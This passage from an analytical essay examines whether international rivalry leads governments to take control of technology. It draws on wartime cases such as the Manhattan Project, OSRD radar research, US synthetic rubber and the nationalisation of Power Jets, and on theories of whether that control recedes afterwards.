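*Correlated failures* make extra teams less valuable. In the second row, a shared obstacle stops all three teams 40 per cent of the time. Each team still has a 30 per cent chance overall, so it must succeed half the time when the obstacle is absent. The probability that at least one team succeeds is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or 52.5 per cent.

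The lower target does not necessarily make a merger more attractive. If the obstacle is a law of physics, it will stop the merged project too, so that project could succeed at most 60 per cent of the time. To beat the target of 52.5 per cent, it would have to succeed in more than 87.5 per cent of the cases where success was possible. If the obstacle is instead a bad design that all three teams happen to choose, a merged project might avoid it, but so might three separate teams if their funder insisted on different designs.

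*Shared results* help separate teams as long as they keep trying different things. If exchanging results raises each team's chance of success to 40 per cent, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 78.4 per cent. But teams that read each other's results may all converge on whichever approach looks best, and fail together. With the shared obstacle added, the figure drops to 57.8 per cent, which is lower than if they had stayed independent and never shared. It may be best to share data about what has failed while making sure that somebody keeps working on the less popular approach.

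*Leaks* favour the merged project if each team is a separate security risk. Suppose that each team has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, whether or not it succeeds, and that any leak to the rival makes success worthless. The chance that at least one of the three teams succeeds and none leaks is then 0.657 × 0.9³, or 47.9 per cent. A merged project with a 10 per cent chance of leaking would need a 53.2 per cent chance of success to match this.

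That calculation probably overstates the benefit of merging, because a project that employs everyone from the three teams may be as likely to leak as all three together. In that case the target goes back to 65.7 per cent. A single spy could also learn much more in the merged project than in one of three sealed-off teams. Merging improves secrecy only if the government can protect one site much better than it could protect three.

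Central control also does not require a single team. The Manhattan Project was under a single command but pursued several routes to the bomb in parallel. Officials can assign work, control access to results and allocate scarce materials while still paying competing teams. The arithmetic helps them decide how many teams to have, but not whether the state should run them.

### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) imagined that continuous threat might lead to a society in which "specialists on violence" replace businessmen as the most powerful group. Its rulers judge every social change by what it adds to fighting strength. Since modern war depends on factories and technicians, the soldiers in charge must also become managers. The government takes over all organised economic activity. Everyone has a duty to work, and those who do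 not fit in must "obey or die". Authority becomes dictatorial and centralised, and legislatures and rival parties disappear.

Lasswell accepts most of the rivalry hypothesis but casts doubt on its premise that governments return their powers. He expects danger to bring central control, and control to bring compulsion. He notes that the great powers had already given their armed forces enormous authority in emergencies, but only temporarily, whereas in a garrison state people come to accept the arrangement as permanent. This resembles the ratchet effect, although a defender of the rivalry hypothesis could answer that the powers remain because the danger does.

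He presented this future as probable but "no dogmatic forecast", and acknowledged that no military state had yet been combined with modern technology. *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes* gives part of the idea some support, arguing that sustained threats to a country's territory create conditions in which groups of officers can take power. But that argument is about who governs, and a junta may be neither willing nor able to direct advanced research.

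### Why the United States did not become one

Friedberg's book tries to explain why the Cold War did not turn the United States into a garrison state. He examined five systems that Washington set up between 1945 and about 1961 for raising money, recruiting soldiers, producing arms, conducting military research and supporting industries important to defence. For each one, he looked at the alternatives that had serious backing at the time. The main alternatives would all have demanded more of the public and created a more intrusive central state, and none was adopted.

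Friedberg gives most of the credit to institutions and ideas. The separation of powers let Congress and the president obstruct each other's plans. In the ideological climate of the early Cold War, opponents could also damage a proposal by calling it "statist", fairly or not. Interest groups used these advantages, but he argues that many officials held back because they sincerely wanted to limit the state.

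This conflicts with Gibler's (2012) theory, which assumes, as is common in conflict research, that leaders want to stay in office and extend their power at home. If Friedberg is right, some of the most senior American officials were among those most determined to stop the state from growing. Even with a frightened public and a cooperative opposition, they could have declined to take more control. Friedberg accepts that rivalry made coming second seem worse, but denies that governments must respond by taking decisions away from firms and individuals.

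The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested that nuclear weapons were the reason for this restraint, because they let even a weak government have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and responded very differently. The two countries faced each other in the same rivalry with the same technology, so neither factor determined the result by itself. But the Soviet Union already had a state-run economy before the Cold War began, and the comparison cannot show which of the many differences between the countries mattered.

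Friedberg also concedes that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but he argues that it grew much less than it could have under such pressure. The rivalry hypothesis is about whether control grows at all, so a defender can accept his account and say that domestic politics affects how much it grows. That defence makes the hypothesis considerably weaker, because if the same rivalry can produce anything from a few contracts to a command economy, we can predict little about what a particular government will do from how intense the rivalry is.

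He adds that restraint helped the United States win by protecting its economy and public support for a long contest. This argument fits Mann's suggestion about Britain in the Second World War.

### Innovation without a fixed form

In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that new technology creates losers, who use politics to resist it. Politicians have more reason to override them when external threats are greater than conflicts at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". But he finds no single set of institutions or policies that all successfully innovative countries share. Taylor therefore supports the premise that rivalry makes falling behind more dangerous, but denies that it leads to any particular kind of control. The external threats he considers include economic ones, such as dependence on imported food or energy, so his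 theory does not isolate the effect of military rivalry.

Linda Weiss argues in *America Inc.?* (2014) that the US security state became a powerful force in technology by working through private firms. Its agencies fund research and buy early products, and some invest in start-ups, as the Central Intelligence Agency does through In-Q-Tel, a venture fund it helped to create in 1999. The firms can sell to civilian customers, and the agencies get technology suited to their needs. Weiss agrees with Friedberg that American hostility to big government shaped these arrangements, but she thinks the result is a strong state that relies on private partners.

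She therefore challenges the assumption that a government must choose between controlling a technology and leaving it to firms. In her account, coercion is also less necessary, because firms cooperate for the money and commercial opportunities. This works best when a firm needs what the agency offers. A company with huge civilian sales can turn down a defence contract at little cost.

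## Wartime programmes: the atomic bomb, radar, rubber and the jet engine

During the Second World War, the United States put an Army general in charge of its atomic bomb project, paid a university to host its main radar laboratory, and let private firms plan a state-owned rubber industry. Britain nationalised the small company that had built its first jet engine but left the large engine makers in private hands. Both governments were fighting the same war, so differences in international rivalry cannot easily explain why they organised the four programmes so differently.

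The rivalry varied over time and between programmes, however. Britain had been at war for more than two years when the United States joined, and the Allies were winning by the time Britain nationalised the jet company in 1944. American officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany already had synthetic rubber, so there was no race to develop it first. The United States needed it because Japan's advance had cut off most of the natural supply.

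| Programme | Who made the main decisions | Who owned the facilities | What the state compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from 1942 | Army officers and their scientists | The state | Land sales, secrecy, priority for supplies |
| Radar research | A civilian agency, with the military | Universities hosted laboratories that the state funded | Secrecy |
| Synthetic rubber | Oil, chemical and tyre companies | The state | Limits on who could use rubber, and for what |
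| Jet engines | A government ministry and several firms | Partly the state, partly firms | The sale of one company |

### The atomic bomb: from committee to Army command

The United States had an atomic programme for almost three years before the Army ran it. In August 1939 a letter from Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and that October the government set up a Uranium Committee. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the committee as badly run and short of money. British scientists overtook it on theory and sent over their report. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, found this out when he flew to America to ask why nobody had replied. He told the physicist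 Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and they pressed the government for a much larger effort.

War with Germany was already under way for most of this period, so fear of a rival was not enough by itself to produce central control. Officials also had to believe the bomb would work. But the United States entered the war nine months before Groves took charge, so the American case alone cannot show whether the war or the British results mattered more.

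Other countries provide a better test, because all five major powers in the war had atomic programmes. Ord finds that Germany and Britain quickly reached a moderate level of political commitment, in 1939 and 1940, but neither came close to the American effort. The Soviet Union gave its programme much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and still had only about 20 scientists working on it in 1943. A government that may lose the war within months has good reason to take scientists off a weapon that needs years to develop, so the most intense rivalry can reduce state effort on a particular technology.

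The Army took over the American bomb programme when the work required factories. The United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. By the end of August 1945 the total was $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Two-thirds of the money went on construction. Ord attributes 60 per cent of the spending to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army separated the uranium isotope needed for a bomb, 20 per cent to the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and 4 per cent to the Los Alamos laboratory. Concentrating labour and materials on a few sites was more difficult than funding the programme, which cost the equivalent of nine days of American war spending.

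Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's production plants. DuPont operated Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman operated one of the main separation plants at Oak Ridge. DuPont was reluctant at first, but Groves persuaded it to take the work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. This counts against the premise that governments compel firms when bargaining fails, since the Army kept bargaining with a large, hesitant firm even though the bomb was urgent.

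The Army compelled landowners to give up property for the sites and suppliers to put the project's orders ahead of others. Most of the workers were free to leave, and many did. Contractor employment peaked at just over 125,000 in June 1944, but Ord reports that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, because bad conditions led to high turnover.

Groves also *compartmentalised* the work, allowing people to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, won scientists more freedom to discuss problems across groups. But secrecy predated the Army's takeover in 1942. In 1939 Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish work on chain reactions, and he later stopped other papers on reactors and plutonium. The need for secrecy therefore does not explain the takeover, because scientists and officials were already withholding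 results under civilian management.

Army control also failed to keep the bomb project secret from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies learned in 1943 that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, which Soviet scientists had wrongly thought impossible. Soviet physicists had already guessed in 1940 that there was an American bomb project, because the names of leading physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals.

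Central command gave Groves the means to try several approaches at once. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The programme tried to separate it using centrifuges, magnets, gas forced through barriers (gaseous diffusion) and temperature differences (thermal diffusion). It also pursued plutonium, which was much cheaper to make but needed a more difficult bomb design. Late in the war, engineers realised that the separation methods worked best at different levels of enrichment, so they connected them in series. The first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were ready within three days of each other.

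The atomic bomb programme still missed the best method of enriching uranium. Engineers abandoned the centrifuge during the war, but small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later made it about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams committed too early to one basic design. A single commander can fund four methods without ensuring that anyone explores each of them properly.

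### Radar: a civilian agency and its contractors

From 1940 one civilian agency supported American research on both fission and radar, and the Army later took over the fission work but not the radar work. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush and other scientists persuaded Roosevelt to create a committee for military research, and in 1941 an executive order expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before the war the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture, and many academics did not want federal money because they feared losing their independence. OSRD had few laboratories of its own, so it signed contracts with universities and companies, which employed the researchers.

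For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all 2,254 contracts issued by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). These contracts went to 461 contractors, who reported 7,910 inventions. They were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices and included work on rockets, penicillin and malaria treatments. The atomic bomb cost over three times as much as all of them combined. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

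OSRD contracted out the work but set the priorities together with the military. Its first condition for any project was that it would help to win the war, so it ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which its leaders regarded as weapons for a later war. The New York Times called Bush "the czar of research". Decisions about research direction were fairly centralised, even though ownership and daily management were not.

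Radar work was also more concentrated than the number of contracts suggests. The parts of a radar set have to work together, so OSRD could not easily divide the problem among hundreds of contractors. It put much of the work in a new central laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Radiation Laboratory, which drew researchers from all over the country. An offshoot at Harvard worked on ways to defeat enemy radar. After the war MIT claimed that the radar project had advanced its field by 25 years in five, but MIT had hosted the project and may have overstated its results.

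The state imposed secrecy on this work but left much to the contractors, many of whom kept the patents on what they invented with public money. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected to this. He also complained that OSRD favoured big business and a handful of universities, and believed this favouritism had slowed wartime technological progress. OSRD's defenders could answer that it had to choose whoever could deliver good results fastest. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an agency in a hurry tends to hire institutions that are already strong.

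Gross and Sampat examined whether the contracts had any effect after the war. They divided the country into *clusters*, each one technology area in one county, and measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares. Patenting grew at the same rate in both groups before 1940 but diverged afterwards. By 1970 the clusters with the highest shares were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD-funded patents.

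Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home to MIT, is the most dramatic case. Its patenting in communications, the category that includes microwave radar, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to its prewar level, but by 1965 it was more than ten times higher. Neither later federal spending nor the wartime inventors' own patents could account for the growth, so Gross and Sampat conclude that researchers and firms had gathered in such places and attracted others.

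OSRD may have picked places that were about to grow anyway. The matching prewar trends make this less likely but do not rule it out. The study also compares places with more and less OSRD research, not contracts with direct state management. It is good evidence that contract research left lasting skills in universities and firms, but it does not show whether an Army radar laboratory would have left fewer. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, by Gross and Sampat, notes that people who want to copy the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project, although OSRD ran the wider programme, and warns against generalising too freely from either.

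### Synthetic rubber: state plants and company plans

The government owned far more of the rubber industry than of radar research, yet it had less influence over the technology. In January 1939 an executive of Standard Oil of New Jersey offered military officials information about synthetic rubber and found that they had no plan in case imports stopped. Standard had a commercial interest in the subject because it had acquired American rights to Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tyres, through agreements with the German chemical company IG Farben.

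In June 1940 the US government set up the Rubber Reserve Company, a state corporation, to stockpile rubber. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the company financed and owned a new synthetic rubber industry. Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and US Rubber designed, built and managed plants for the government, while oil and chemical firms made the ingredients. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts the number of government plants at around 51.

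The synthetic rubber plants cost about $700 million. *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a short history from the Library of Congress, states that the United States spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb. The bomb cost far more than the plants, so this can be right only if it includes other spending, such as running the plants and buying rubber.

Competing firms also shared their technology. According to Time magazine, the owners of American synthetic-rubber patents pooled them in Rubber Reserve on 19 December 1941, largely because of "nudges" from the Justice Department. The department enforces competition law, so the nudges may have carried a threat, but the word is too vague to establish coercion. In return, the firms received licences, and they agreed to exchange technical information.

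In *Synthetic Rubber*, a critical study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) argued that the state had paid for the industry without directing it. "The Government did not plan; it bargained," he wrote. The government paid companies their costs plus a fixed fee to run the plants. Rubber Reserve had almost no technical staff to judge their proposals. Its main expert worked part-time and also had to pass technical information between the firms and settle their patent disputes.

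Solo used the example of butadiene, a gas that is the main ingredient of Buna S, to show how the agreements could discourage progress. Each producer received its costs plus a royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound. It had to share the royalty if it used another firm's patented process, but it could keep the full amount if it used its own, and the government would cover its costs even if that process was wasteful. A company could therefore lose money by switching to another firm's better process.

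By the summer of 1942 critics were accusing Standard and its partners of excluding rival processes. Solo rejected the idea of a conspiracy, arguing that the companies dominated the programme because they had created it when no government agency could. Roosevelt appointed the Rubber Survey Committee, under the financier Bernard Baruch, to investigate. It recommended building more capacity but making no further substitutions in the existing plans, which left the choice of technology largely unchanged. That September Roosevelt also created a Rubber Director, with central responsibility for speeding up the programme.

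Output grew enormously. The figures below, from the teaching site PSLC, are for GR-S, the government's name for Buna S.

| Year | GR-S output (tons) |
|---|---:|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Solo nevertheless called the programme a failure by its own standards, because planners had expected 1943 to be the critical year. The Baruch committee had called for 596,000 tons of all synthetic rubbers that year, and the plants produced 217,235, little more than a third. The Allies escaped the consequences partly because they put off the invasion of France until 1944. By then the shortage was in natural rubber. Conversable Economist's *When rubber was the critical imported good* (2026) quotes the economist Alexander Field as explaining that manufacturers had to blend natural rubber into almost every product. Synthetic rubber piled up while the stocks of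 natural rubber needed for large truck and aircraft tyres ran down.

The shortfall in 1943 was mainly due to competition with the aviation fuel programme. Most of the planned butadiene capacity used petroleum, and aviation fuel needed the same ingredients and engineers. Other plants made butadiene from alcohol, a simpler process that Standard's group had not favoured and that was included in the programme largely because of public pressure. These plants produced 129,685 of the 157,435 short tons made in 1943, and at times ran at more than twice their rated capacity. Solo concluded that most of the petroleum plants were a waste of wartime resources, but in 1942 nobody could have counted on the alcohol plants exceeding their design by so much. The episode supports the case for pursuing more than one approach, though in this case outsiders insisted on it rather than a central commander.

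Compulsion fell mainly on the people who used rubber. The government rationed tyres and restricted the manufacture of some rubber products, including golf balls. *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs* (Wilson, 1945) records that it was illegal to make more than one grade of car or truck tyre, a rule intended to maximise tyre production. These orders dealt with a shortage and had little to do with who developed the technology. They would have made sense even if nobody had invented synthetic rubber.

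### Power Jets: taking over a firm made of people

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, designed one of the first jet engines, and in 1936 he and his backers formed a company, Power Jets, to develop it. By 1943 Power Jets was one of several British firms working on jets under government contract. Rolls-Royce had taken over the car maker Rover's jet work at the start of that year. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, nearly every engine company was by then producing its own designs, and Power Jets could no longer earn a realistic income.

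Late in 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, told Whittle that he intended to nationalise only Power Jets. According to Hansard (1944), he told Parliament the following April that Britain needed a permanent, state-owned research centre for gas turbines, the type of engine that powers a jet, but was too short of construction labour and materials to build one. The state had paid for the factory that Power Jets occupied, so he told the directors that the government would have to take it back, which would leave the company idle until the end of the war. As an alternative, he offered to buy the whole business.

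The directors chose to sell, but they were effectively coerced. *Power Jets a brief resumé* records that they reluctantly accepted about £135,000 after the ministry had refused to let an arbitrator set the price. Whittle, who had earlier offered his shares to the state, received none of the money. By his account, Cripps made the threat and the offer together, whereas the rivalry hypothesis predicts that governments compel only after bargaining fails. He also did not mention Germany. He said his aim was a lasting national capability, and he mentioned the war only to explain why builders were scarce.

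One member of Parliament asked whether the government would also nationalise important inventions owned by "the bigger combines". The government did not nationalise the other jet firms, and Cripps assured the House that they would go on developing engines and would receive the new centre's results (Hansard, 20 April 1944). His treatment of Power Jets fits Mann's view that capitalist democracies are strong against small groups but weak against dominant ones. Another, less cynical explanation is that the state wanted a research centre and had no use for Rolls-Royce's production lines, and seizing them would have disrupted the supply of engines.

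The staff initially stayed after the takeover. The state kept the company as a separate body, added "Research and Development" to its name and merged it with the gas turbine division of the government's aircraft laboratory, an arrangement that lasted about two years. But wartime labour rules restricted their freedom to leave essential work, so their staying does not show that they accepted the change.

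In 1946 the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment, a research body that would leave engine manufacture to industry. Sixteen specialist engineers resigned. In Hansard (1946), Frederick Erroll, a member of Parliament, suggested that they preferred private enterprise and did not want to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". John Wilmot, the minister of supply, did not answer this directly, but said that they felt unable to accept employment on the new work and that he was confident of replacing them. Erroll's explanation implies that the engineers objected to working for the state at all, while Wilmot's suggests that they might have stayed with a state-owned firm that let them design complete engines.

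The timing of the resignations gives Wilmot's explanation some support, because they followed the change in the team's work rather than the change of owner. Wilmot also admitted that the government could not have changed the work in wartime, when it could not risk any disruption. So ministers knew that the team might break up, and they waited until they could accept losing it.

Britain could withstand the departure of Whittle's team because knowledge of the jet engine had already spread. *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, a newspaper article from May 1946, reports that many companies had improved on the original engine during the war and that Britain had passed the results to the United States step by step. According to the Science Museum Group's *Power jets (Whittle) W2/700 Turbojet engine, with starter motor*, established firms had taken over manufacturing by the time Power Jets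 produced the W2/700, which its engineers considered their best engine.

The Power Jets case suggests that a state can take over a firm whose value lies in its people, but may not keep those people for long. Cripps acquired the factory and the company at once, but he kept the team only as long as its members had interesting work or could not easily leave. The case doesn't show what happens when a government seizes the only organisation able to make something, because Rolls-Royce was already building jet engines. Otherwise, the loss of sixteen engineers would have mattered much more.

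### Which features went with tighter control

The state tended to own plants that were large and offered no safe commercial return. Nobody could sell enriched uranium to the public. Synthetic rubber had customers, but it cost more than natural rubber, which was likely to come back on the market after the war. Either kind of plant could have bankrupted a private owner. Radar research needed far less capital, and the government could get what it wanted by paying existing universities.

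Ownership gave the government control of a technology only where it also had the expertise to direct the work. The state owned both the atomic plants and the rubber plants, and contractors ran them. Groves could direct his contractors because the project employed scientists who understood the bomb better than any company did. In rubber, the companies had years of experience and Rubber Reserve had a part-time adviser, so the agency followed its contractors' plans. OSRD owned much less than Rubber Reserve but had more say over research, because scientists ran it.

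Secrecy was tightest where a rival had most to learn. Even knowing that an atomic bomb was possible was valuable to other governments, because they could then expect a huge investment to succeed. Germany had little to learn from American rubber plants that used German chemistry, and the state pushed the firms in that programme to share their knowledge with each other. Secrecy did not require military command, since OSRD kept radar secret through contracts with civilians.

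The state used compulsion most often where several users needed the same scarce resource. It ordered suppliers to serve the bomb project first, rationed tyres, and threatened to take back the Whetstone factory that Power Jets occupied. The war caused these shortages, which gives the rivalry hypothesis some indirect support. But it also means a rivalry without general mobilisation might produce much less coercion, even if officials considered the technology just as important.

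Four cases are too few to separate the effects of all these features, particularly because the atomic bomb had nearly all of them: huge plants, no civilian market, valuable secrets and an urgent need for scarce materials. Fission and radar are the most informative comparison, because the same civilian agency was supporting research on both by the end of 1940. Both were secret, and officials thought either could affect the outcome of the war. The Army took over fission when the work moved from university laboratories to industrial plants on an unprecedented scale, while radar research stayed at MIT. Industrial scale is therefore the best-supported explanation for the move to Army command, although officials may also have wanted soldiers in charge of such a destructive weapon.

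## Whether control recedes when the crisis ends

The rivalry hypothesis predicts that governments give up control of a technology once the rivalry eases. The American railways show why this is hard to check. President Wilson took them over in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, about sixteen months after the armistice. But the law he used stayed in force, and President Truman used it to seize the railways again in 1950.

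Ownership, day-to-day direction and reserve authority can recede separately. *Day-to-day direction* consists of the decisions officials make, such as which freight moves first. *Reserve authority* is a power the law gives officials but they are not using. Officials can stop giving orders in an afternoon, but selling a factory takes longer because the state has to find a buyer. Reserve authority usually lasts until its expiry date or repeal, and legislators have little reason to spend time repealing a power nobody is using.

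The test also depends on when each rivalry eased. The rivalry with Germany eased in November 1918, and those with Germany and Japan ended in 1945. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was plain by March 1947, when Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 intensified it. The hypothesis therefore predicts a large retreat of state control after 1918, a shorter one between 1945 and 1947, and little or none in the following decade.

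### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known theory of why control might not fully recede in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides each episode into five stages:

1. Pre-crisis normality: the government grows slowly, because organised opponents block or weaken most important proposals.
2. Expansion: a frightened public demands that officials "do something". Officials bring out plans they have wanted for years, and interest groups stop opposing one another's favourite measures so that each gets its own.
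3. Maturity: the emergency measures are in full operation.
4. Retrenchment: the crisis ends and the government gives up some of what it gained.
5. Post-crisis normality: slow growth resumes from a higher level.

Higgs measures the ratchet against the size the government would have reached without the crisis. Suppose a government of size 100 grows by 2 per cent a year, so that it would reach about 122 after ten years without a crisis. If a crisis pushes it up to 180 and it falls back to 140 by year ten, the ratchet accounts for 18 points. If it falls back to 115, it is still larger than before the crisis, but there has been no ratchet. But nobody can observe how large the government would have become without the crisis, and "size" in Higgs's theory combines spending, scope and power, which have no common unit.

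According to Higgs, some emergency agencies survive under new names or in new departments, some emergency laws stay in force, and courts treat wartime rulings as precedents. He gives most weight to a change in what the public expects of government. He thinks the ratchet works only where people already see the government as the first place to turn in an emergency. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes Higgs's example of the 1890s, when the federal government intervened forcefully in labour unrest in Chicago but showed no interest in work relief for the unemployed.

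Higgs's theory predicts that government control recedes only partly after any national emergency, whether or not foreign rivalry caused it. The crises he considers include the Great Depression and the financial collapse of 2008.

### The displacement effect

British government spending rose from 9 per cent of gross national product in 1890 to 37 per cent in 1955, according to *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961). Spending peaked during wars or preparations for war, then settled on a plateau higher than the previous one.

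Peacock and Wiseman call this the *displacement effect*. In calm times, the taxes people consider tolerable limit public spending, even if people would like more public services. A major war makes them accept taxes they would once have refused, and they go on accepting them afterwards. War also reveals social problems that officials and the public had neglected, such as poor housing and health care. Peacock and Wiseman call this the *inspection effect*.

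They checked several other explanations. The peaks and plateaus remained after they adjusted for population and prices, and unemployment could not account for any permanent rise. The pattern also held when they subtracted war pensions, interest on war debt and even peacetime defence. The lasting increase was therefore more than the continuing costs of the wars, and much of it went on social services. This is good evidence that wars left Britain with a bigger state, but not that the state kept control of industry, because a government can keep its wartime taxes and still return every factory it took over.

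Peacock and Wiseman did not claim that the effect was inevitable, and it seems to vary between countries. *Public Expenditure*, an economics text, cites 1969 research in which the effect operated only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars and was weaker in the United States.

### What the statistics can and cannot test

Larger samples give the ratchet only mixed support. In *Crises and Government*, Young and Bologna (2016) studied 70 countries from 1966 to 2010. Using Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's dates for financial crises, they estimated how the size and scope of government changed over the five and ten years after a crisis. They also compared countries' total change over four decades. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over ten years, the opposite of a ratchet. But countries that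 spent more years in crisis ended up with weaker legal systems and property rights.

An earlier version of Bologna and Young's study associated banking crises with a smaller state and foreign debt crises with a larger one. The change between versions suggests that the estimates are fragile. More importantly, none of these crises was a war, so the study tests whether emergencies in general enlarge government and provides little evidence about rivalry.

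Other researchers have found ratchets in special circumstances. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2001) found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, government spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and only partly fell in recoveries, which left a long-run increase of about 2 per cent of gross domestic product. Bjørnskov and Rode found that in 68 countries from 1975 to 2010, the response to a crisis depended on the ideology of the government in office, which fits Higgs's view that a crisis is not enough by itself.

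All these studies track money, so they can miss state control of technology. A secrecy order costs the government almost nothing, and even thousands of them would barely affect a budget. Selling a state factory brings in money, but the buyer may have to follow the same rules as before. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs complains that economists reject his theory because they treat it as a claim about spending alone. He says they overlook, for example, the generation of lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War, acquired a taste for power, and influenced foreign policy for decades.

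Higgs is right that spending is a poor measure of power, but his theory is about attitudes that no statistic can capture, which makes it very hard to refute. Particular powers are easier to trace because they have start and end dates.

### Railways and radio after the First World War

In August 1916, while the United States was still at peace, Congress passed an Army spending act of some fifty pages. As Lanke recounts, one clause let the president take control of "any system or systems of transportation" in time of war. Wilson used it to seize the railways sixteen months later, when congestion was holding up freight on its way to the ports.

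The government ran the railways as one system but never owned them. A new Railroad Administration sent traffic by the quickest route, whichever company owned the track, and paid the companies a rent based on their earnings before the takeover. Its head, William McAdoo, asked Congress to extend federal control for five years after the war. The railway unions wanted the government to buy the railways. Congress rejected both proposals and returned the lines on 1 March 1920.

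The act that returned the railways to their owners also strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The commission could now set minimum rates, and railways needed its approval to issue shares or abandon a line. Regulation therefore tightened as the government stopped running the railways day to day, at a time when the United States had no enemy comparable to wartime Germany. The railways' weak finances and memories of wartime congestion explain the new rules better than any foreign threat.

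Radio was a newer technology and closer to the military. In April 1917 the Navy took over commercial stations under a 1912 law, and the government shut down amateur ones. The Navy also bought many stations, so the state owned them as well as directing them. Naval leaders wanted a permanent government monopoly, but their bill failed in Congress after the armistice. The Navy returned the remaining private stations by March 1920. The president kept the power to take over radio stations in an emergency, and Congress included a version of it in the Communications Act of 1934.

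The Navy then sought influence through a private company. In 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating to buy General Electric's high-power transmitters, which were among the best for sending signals across oceans. Naval officers urged General Electric to refuse the deal, because British firms already dominated undersea cables. General Electric bought Marconi's American subsidiary instead and used it to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October. RCA's rules limited foreign shareholdings to 20 per cent and let a government representative attend board meetings.

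The founding of RCA resembles the partnerships Linda Weiss describes in the later security state. It also complicates the rivalry hypothesis. State direction and ownership of radio receded as expected after the First World War, but officials still wanted long-distance radio under American control because they were worried about Britain, a recent ally.

### Demobilisation after 1945

Production controls ended even faster than railway control had. The War Production Board, which had decided what factories could make and which materials they received, withdrew most of its orders within weeks of Japan's surrender and closed in November 1945. Price controls lasted longer, but most ended in 1946.

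Vannevar Bush always intended OSRD, the civilian agency that ran wartime research contracts, to be temporary. It wound down after the war and formally closed at the end of 1947, but other agencies kept using its methods. The National Institutes of Health took over many of its medical contracts, and the Office of Naval Research, created in 1946, began paying universities for basic science. This is the kind of relocation Higgs describes, but these agencies mainly inherited the practice of paying for research. Universities could turn the money down, so the state retained influence without much coercion.

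The government kept some of its rubber plants for ten years after the war. It closed or sold others soon after the war ended, but a law of 1948 required it to keep enough capacity for an emergency and allowed it to make manufacturers use some synthetic rubber. It restarted idle plants when the Korean War began. In 1953 Congress voted to sell the government's plants, and in 1955 oil, chemical and tyre companies bought most of those that remained. The contracts required buyers to keep the plants available for national security for ten years.

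The rivalry hypothesis does not easily explain the sale. Fighting in Korea had ended, but the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and officials in Washington did not think the larger contest was over. A better explanation is that the plants had become worth buying. The government had built them because no company would take the risk, but since then chemists had improved synthetic rubber, demand for tyres had grown, and private owners could expect a profit.

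### Atomic energy

After the Second World War, the United States gave the state a permanent monopoly over atomic energy. The Army had directed the wartime work through temporary powers and contracts. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made a new civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Act also barred private patents on atomic weapons and on processes used solely to make fissionable material. It created a category called restricted data, which covered information about weapons and fissionable material unless the commission released it. Lawyers describe such information as "born secret", because a private scientist's idea could fall under the law as soon as she had it.

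Worsening relations with the Soviet Union may help to explain the monopoly. But in the same year the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic facilities everywhere, including American ones. The officials behind the proposal thought atomic energy needed central control even if the great powers cooperated. This suggests that they wanted state control partly because the technology was dangerous, and not only because of rivalry.

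The US government loosened its nuclear monopoly while the Cold War continued. A 1954 act let companies build and own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the nuclear fuel. Ten years later Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel too. Rivalry was one reason for the 1954 act. Supporters of private nuclear power feared that other countries would lead the new industry, and a Soviet reactor began supplying electricity in June 1954, two months before President Eisenhower signed the act. Rivalry could therefore be an argument both for keeping weapons in state hands and for letting firms into civilian power.

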